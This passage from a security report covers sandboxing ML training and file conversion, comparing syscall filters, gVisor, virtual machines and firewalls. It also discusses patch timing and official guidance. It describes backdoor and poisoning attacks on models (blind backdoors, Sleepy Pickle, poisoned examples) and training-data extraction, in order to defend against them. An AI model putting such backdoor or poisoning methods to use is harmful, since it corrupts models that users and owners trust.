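The simplest barrier is a separate account for each job, with only the permissions that job needs. If a training job's account can read the dataset but not write to it, hostile code in the job can't change the files for the next job, though it can still change each batch in its own memory. The barrier also depends on the kernel enforcing permissions correctly, which failed with Copy Fail, a flaw that let users change the cached contents of files they could only read.

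A *system-call filter* limits what a process can ask the kernel to do. On Linux, a program can give the kernel a list of permitted calls before it handles any untrusted data. The kernel then refuses any call that is not on the list. A program that converts images only needs to read one file and write another, so its filter can forbid network connections and new processes. Copy Fail required a special kind of socket (a communication channel) to reach the kernel's encryption functions. A filter that refused that kind of socket would have blocked the attack.

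These filters can check the numbers passed in a system call but not the memory those numbers point to, so they can block a program from opening files altogether but can't restrict which files it opens. Permitted calls still run in the host's kernel. Northflank's *What is gVisor* points out that a filter therefore relies on the kernel having no exploitable flaw in those calls. A training job needs far more calls than an image converter, so its filter leaves more of the kernel exposed.

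Containers usually combine a filter with a separate view of files, processes and the network. They make accidents less likely and limit many attacks, but one flaw in the shared kernel can defeat all these restrictions.

### gVisor

gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a second kernel between a container and the host. This second kernel, called the Sentry, is an ordinary program without the host kernel's privileges. When a program in the container calls `read`, the call goes to gVisor's own version of `read`, as Bogomolov (2023), in *Releasing Systrap*, explains. The Sentry makes its own calls to the host only when it needs something from it, and a strict filter limits those calls.

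An attacker usually has to take over the Sentry and then find a flaw in the small part of the host's kernel that the Sentry can reach. gVisor's *GPU Support* gives the example of CVE-2022-0185, a Linux kernel flaw. A program inside gVisor reaches only the Sentry's version of the vulnerable functions, and the filter stops a compromised Sentry from calling the real ones. Judging from gVisor's design, Copy Fail should have been out of reach for the same reason.

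GPUs weaken this protection. Programs control an NVIDIA GPU by sending commands to its driver, which runs in the host's kernel. gVisor passes supported commands to the driver almost unchanged. It blocks the rest, but hostile code can still exploit flaws in the supported ones. gVisor also doesn't check the memory areas that the GPU accesses directly. Its developers tell users to keep the driver up to date with or without gVisor. gVisor supports only certain GPU models and driver versions.

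The slowdown depends on what a job does. According to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, arithmetic and ordinary memory access run at full speed, while system calls, file operations and network traffic take longer. gVisor (2023) argues that machine learning suits this design because programs mostly communicate with the GPU through shared memory. But loading data takes many system calls, about 12 million in the image-training job that Morris and colleagues traced. If gVisor added ten microseconds to each call, an illustrative figure, the job's processes would share two minutes of extra work.

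Copying data from the GPU can be a larger problem. In tests included with *nvproxy*, a code change proposed for gVisor in 2026, one-gigabyte copies from a GPU to ordinary memory ran at 5.11 gigabytes per second in gVisor and 10.82 in a normal container. At those speeds, a 100-gigabyte checkpoint would take about 20 seconds to leave the GPU instead of nine. gVisor's developers describe the overhead for GPU work as "negligible", which may be true of the arithmetic but was not true of these copies. The slowdown occurred under one Linux memory setting, and the proposed change fixes it.

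### Why a kernel flaw doesn't necessarily defeat a virtual machine

A virtual machine has its own kernel. A program called a *hypervisor* divides the physical computer among virtual machines and controls which physical memory each one can use. An attacker who exploits a kernel flaw inside a virtual machine gains control of that machine's kernel, its page cache and every process in it. The host and the other virtual machines have their own kernels and page caches, so the attacker needs another flaw to reach them, for example in the hypervisor or in a virtual device. An attacker inside a container can reach the host and its other containers with the kernel flaw alone.

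The same separation would have limited NVIDIAScape. The vulnerable hook ran outside the container, on whatever machine hosted it, so gVisor might not have helped. If each customer had been given a virtual machine with its own copy of NVIDIA's toolkit, a customer's hostile container would have taken over only that customer's virtual machine.

Owners can undo this protection by letting virtual machines share a writable folder. Rowhammer is also a concern, because virtual machines on one computer may use neighbouring rows of the same memory chips. Virtual machines also make it harder to share expensive hardware between small jobs, because each machine needs memory for its own kernel and usually a whole GPU or a fixed part of one.

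### What blocking network traffic can't stop

Most of the malware described in this report needed network access. The LiteLLM malware sent stolen credentials to a domain the attackers controlled, and the fake Qwen2 models opened reverse shells or mined cryptocurrency. A firewall that blocks all outgoing connections from a training job would have stopped the credentials from leaving, although the malware could still have read them.

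Allowing connections only to a few trusted sites gives weaker protection. The malware that JFrog found in November 2026 uploaded stolen data to a Hugging Face repository, so a firewall that allowed uploads to Hugging Face would have let the data through.

A firewall cannot stop corruption that leaves in the model's weights. The blind backdoor of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov changes the loss inside the training process and never contacts the attacker. The owner then releases the trained weights to users as planned. Hostile training code could also make a model memorise private records, which anyone able to query the model might later extract. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) lists training-data extraction and malware hidden in weights among the risks of AI supply chains.

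### Converting untrusted files in a disposable machine

These barriers work better together. Suppose an owner wants to train an image classifier on pictures from strangers, starting from weights in a downloaded pickle file. One arrangement would work like this:

1. The owner starts a new virtual machine with no credentials and no network connection, and copies the untrusted files into it.
2. A program in that machine decodes each picture into plain pixel values. It loads the weights with PyTorch's restricted loader and saves them as safetensors, which can't contain code.
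3. A small program outside the machine checks the results. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three bytes per pixel must be exactly 150,528 bytes long. Each array of weights must have the expected name, type and shape. The program rejects everything else.
4. The owner deletes the virtual machine and records hashes of the accepted files.
5. The training job runs in another virtual machine, also without credentials or a network connection. It can read the converted files but not write to them, and it saves checkpoints to an empty disk in a format that can't contain code.

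The checking program has to be simple because hostile code in the first machine can write anything to the output, including data that exploits a flaw in a complicated parser. Conversion doesn't need a GPU, so the files most likely to carry an exploit never reach the GPU driver.

| Route | What the arrangement stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit in an image, or code in a pickle file | The code can't leave the disposable machine without a further flaw | The code can choose the pixels or weights that come out |
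| File that alters other people's samples in memory | Damage to files converted in other machines | Damage to files in the same machine |
| Code or hidden instructions supplied with a model | Neither is in the converted weights | The owner needs a safe source for any code or template the model requires |
| Picture that two decoders show differently | A reviewer can see the same pixels as the model | The mismatch, if nobody looks at the converted pixels |
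| Poisoned examples or backdoored weights | Nothing | Both pass through as valid numbers |
| Hostile package in the training job | Theft of credentials and changes to the stored dataset | Changes to the batch, the loss and the weights |
| Kernel flaw that the training job exploits | Direct access to other virtual machines | Control of everything in the job's own machine |
| Rowhammer from another customer | Nothing, unless the owner rents the whole computer | Flipped bits in memory |
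| Insider or thief with permission to replace models | Nothing | The stored model |

The table is inferred from how each barrier works, because nobody has reported a test of this exact arrangement. It shows that the arrangement protects the machine and the stored files much better than it protects the new model.

Conversion can make the Sleepy Pickle attack permanent. The attack changes the weights in memory as a file loads, so a converter that let its code run would save the altered weights as a clean-looking safetensors file. Step 2 therefore uses the restricted loader even though the machine is disposable. The virtual machine is there in case the loader has a flaw, as it did in 2025 and 2026.

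Using one machine for thousands of files would also recreate the problem that Stevens and colleagues found in Malheur, where one archive changed other people's samples. Starting a new machine for each contributor would prevent this but take more time.

### What memory-safe parsers would change

Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Go check each array access and prevent a program from using memory it has freed. In ordinary Rust or Go code, the oversized palette in the BMP file would have caused an error instead of overwriting the heap. The Sentry is written in Go partly for this reason.

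Memory-safe programs often call older code that isn't memory-safe. Python is memory-safe, but Python programs usually decode images with libraries written in C or C++, so the main program's language is a poor guide to the risk. Programmers can also turn off some checks in safe languages to gain speed or communicate with hardware.

Memory safety doesn't guarantee that a parser's output is correct. The OpenCV bug that hid a face was a rendering error, and a programmer could make the same mistake in Rust. A parser that stops with an error can still interrupt a service or a training run. In most cases, safer languages would prevent a malformed file from causing code execution, but they would not prevent two decoders from silently producing different output from the same file.

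### Should owners update immediately or wait?

Copy Fail shows how little time an owner may have to install a fix after a flaw becomes public. According to UCLA's timeline, researchers reported the Linux flaw on 23 March 2026, and developers committed a fix on 1 April. Public disclosure followed on 29 April, a working exploit was online within 24 hours, and there were reports of attacks by 30 April. The fix was in the main Linux source four weeks before disclosure, but it protected a machine only after the machine's Linux distributor had packaged it and the owner had installed it.

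The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends "update by default", with automatic updates turned on, according to National Technology's *NCSC urges organisations to prepare for ‘vulnerability patch wave’*. To guard against malicious packages, however, Real Python's *Supply Chain Security for the Age of AI-Speed Exploits* recommends a cooldown, which means waiting before installing new releases.

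Owners can follow both recommendations by installing updates to the kernel, GPU driver and container tools as soon as the distributor releases them, and waiting a few days before installing routine releases of Python packages. They can update a package sooner if an audit finds a known flaw in the installed version. They should confirm the flaw in a separate vulnerability database, because an attacker who controls a project's account, as in the October attack on LiteLLM, could describe a malicious release as an urgent fix.

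Kernel updates usually require a restart, which is a particular problem for training runs that last for weeks. Frequent checkpoints reduce the work lost in a restart, so they make it easier to patch promptly.

### Has AI shortened the time between disclosure and attack?

The evidence from 2026 is mixed, partly because people measure different things. Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026) analysed flaws that VulnCheck knows attackers have used. OODA Loop's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* (2026) describes a website, the Zero-Day Clock, that gives a much more alarming figure. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* cites a Verizon report on how long organisations take to fix flaws.

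| Measure | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from CVE publication to known exploitation (Garrity) | 120 days in 2025 | 80 days in the first half |
| Share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before publication day (Garrity) | 28.93% in 2025 | 23.43% in the first half |
| Mean time from discovery to exploitation (Zero-Day Clock) | Nearly a year in 2021 | Just over a day |
| Mean time to fix a flaw fully (Verizon) | 32 days | 43 days |

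Garrity's median and the Zero-Day Clock's mean can't both come from the same flaws counted the same way, unless many attacks came long before publication. If every attack came on or after publication day, a median of 80 days would require a mean of at least 40.

Even the fall in the median from 120 days to 80 could be due to attackers having more recent flaws to choose from, rather than working faster. The number of published CVEs rose 45% from the previous half-year, which alone could lower the median. Garrity also found that the number of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication held steady at roughly 200, compared with 196 and 194 in the figures for the two previous years.

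Flaws that AI helped to find were no more likely to be exploited than others. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%, compared with 1.4% for all flaws. Many of the 1,061 were new, so attackers may yet exploit more of them. The comparison also doesn't measure the use of AI to turn published fixes into exploits, which is probably how AI helps attackers most and doesn't depend on who found the flaw.

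More recent reports suggest this is happening. Real Python describes an October 2026 attack on a PHP flaw that began within hours of the fix. In November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency added that none of these attacks used new weaknesses. VulnCheck's figures end in June, so they don't cover the reported rise.

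Slow patching is a problem whichever measure is right. If organisations take an average of 43 days to fix a flaw, they will often still be vulnerable to the 200 or so flaws that attackers used within a month.

### Where official guidance goes beyond the evidence

Governments have responded by asking for faster patching. In June 2026 CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, ordered federal agencies to set patching deadlines by risk. The risk depends on whether a machine is exposed to the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. According to the security company Tenable, agencies must patch the most dangerous flaws within three days and also check for signs of a break-in. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that after AI models broke into the UK government's hardest test network, the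 NCSC advised organisations in December to reduce their internet exposure and patch within hours.

Internet exposure is a poor guide to which flaws to fix first on a training cluster, although it is a sensible one for most organisations. Wiz warned that exposure was irrelevant to the NVIDIAScape vulnerability, because the attack arrived inside a container image. A cluster with no public address can still run strangers' images, packages and model files every day, so its owner should rank kernel and container flaws by who can run code on the cluster.

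Guidance on AI supply chains supports much of the conversion arrangement. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from seven other countries advise organisations to quarantine outside data on isolated systems, test it before moving it, and give software the fewest permissions it needs. They don't say whether a container is isolated enough, which Copy Fail showed matters. They link the risks they describe to a taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency, which gives organisations common names for the attacks.

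The agencies also recommend safe formats and weights-only loading, which they say "rarely have significant downsides". That understates the problem for older models, since about 15% of the pickle-only repositories that Kellas and colleagues examined had a model the weights-only loader would reject. The advice is still good, but owners should expect some models to fail to load and decide beforehand what to do about them, or engineers may turn the protection off.

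Advice on poisoned data has weaker support. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), co-written with CISA, the FBI and agencies from three other countries, suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" a few poisoned samples so that the model forgets them. Five months later, Souly and colleagues' 250-document study found that extra clean text made little difference to their main attack. Further clean training did weaken one of their backdoors, but an owner can't assume that a larger dataset is safe.

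The NSA document also treats abrupt, dramatic changes in a model's behaviour as a likely sign of attack and slow changes as a likely sign of *data drift*, a gradual shift of the inputs away from the training data. That rule would miss most of the backdoors in this report, because their designers tried to leave accuracy on ordinary inputs unchanged. It would also miss the (A)iSpy attack that lowered accuracy only slightly.

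The Australian-led guidance cites joint reporting as confirmation that attackers already poison training data, but it doesn't name a victim or describe an incident. The NSA document explains how someone could poison web data cheaply, but it doesn't identify a real case either. It is more cautious about defences, and calls the filtering of malicious training data "a best-effort endeavor".
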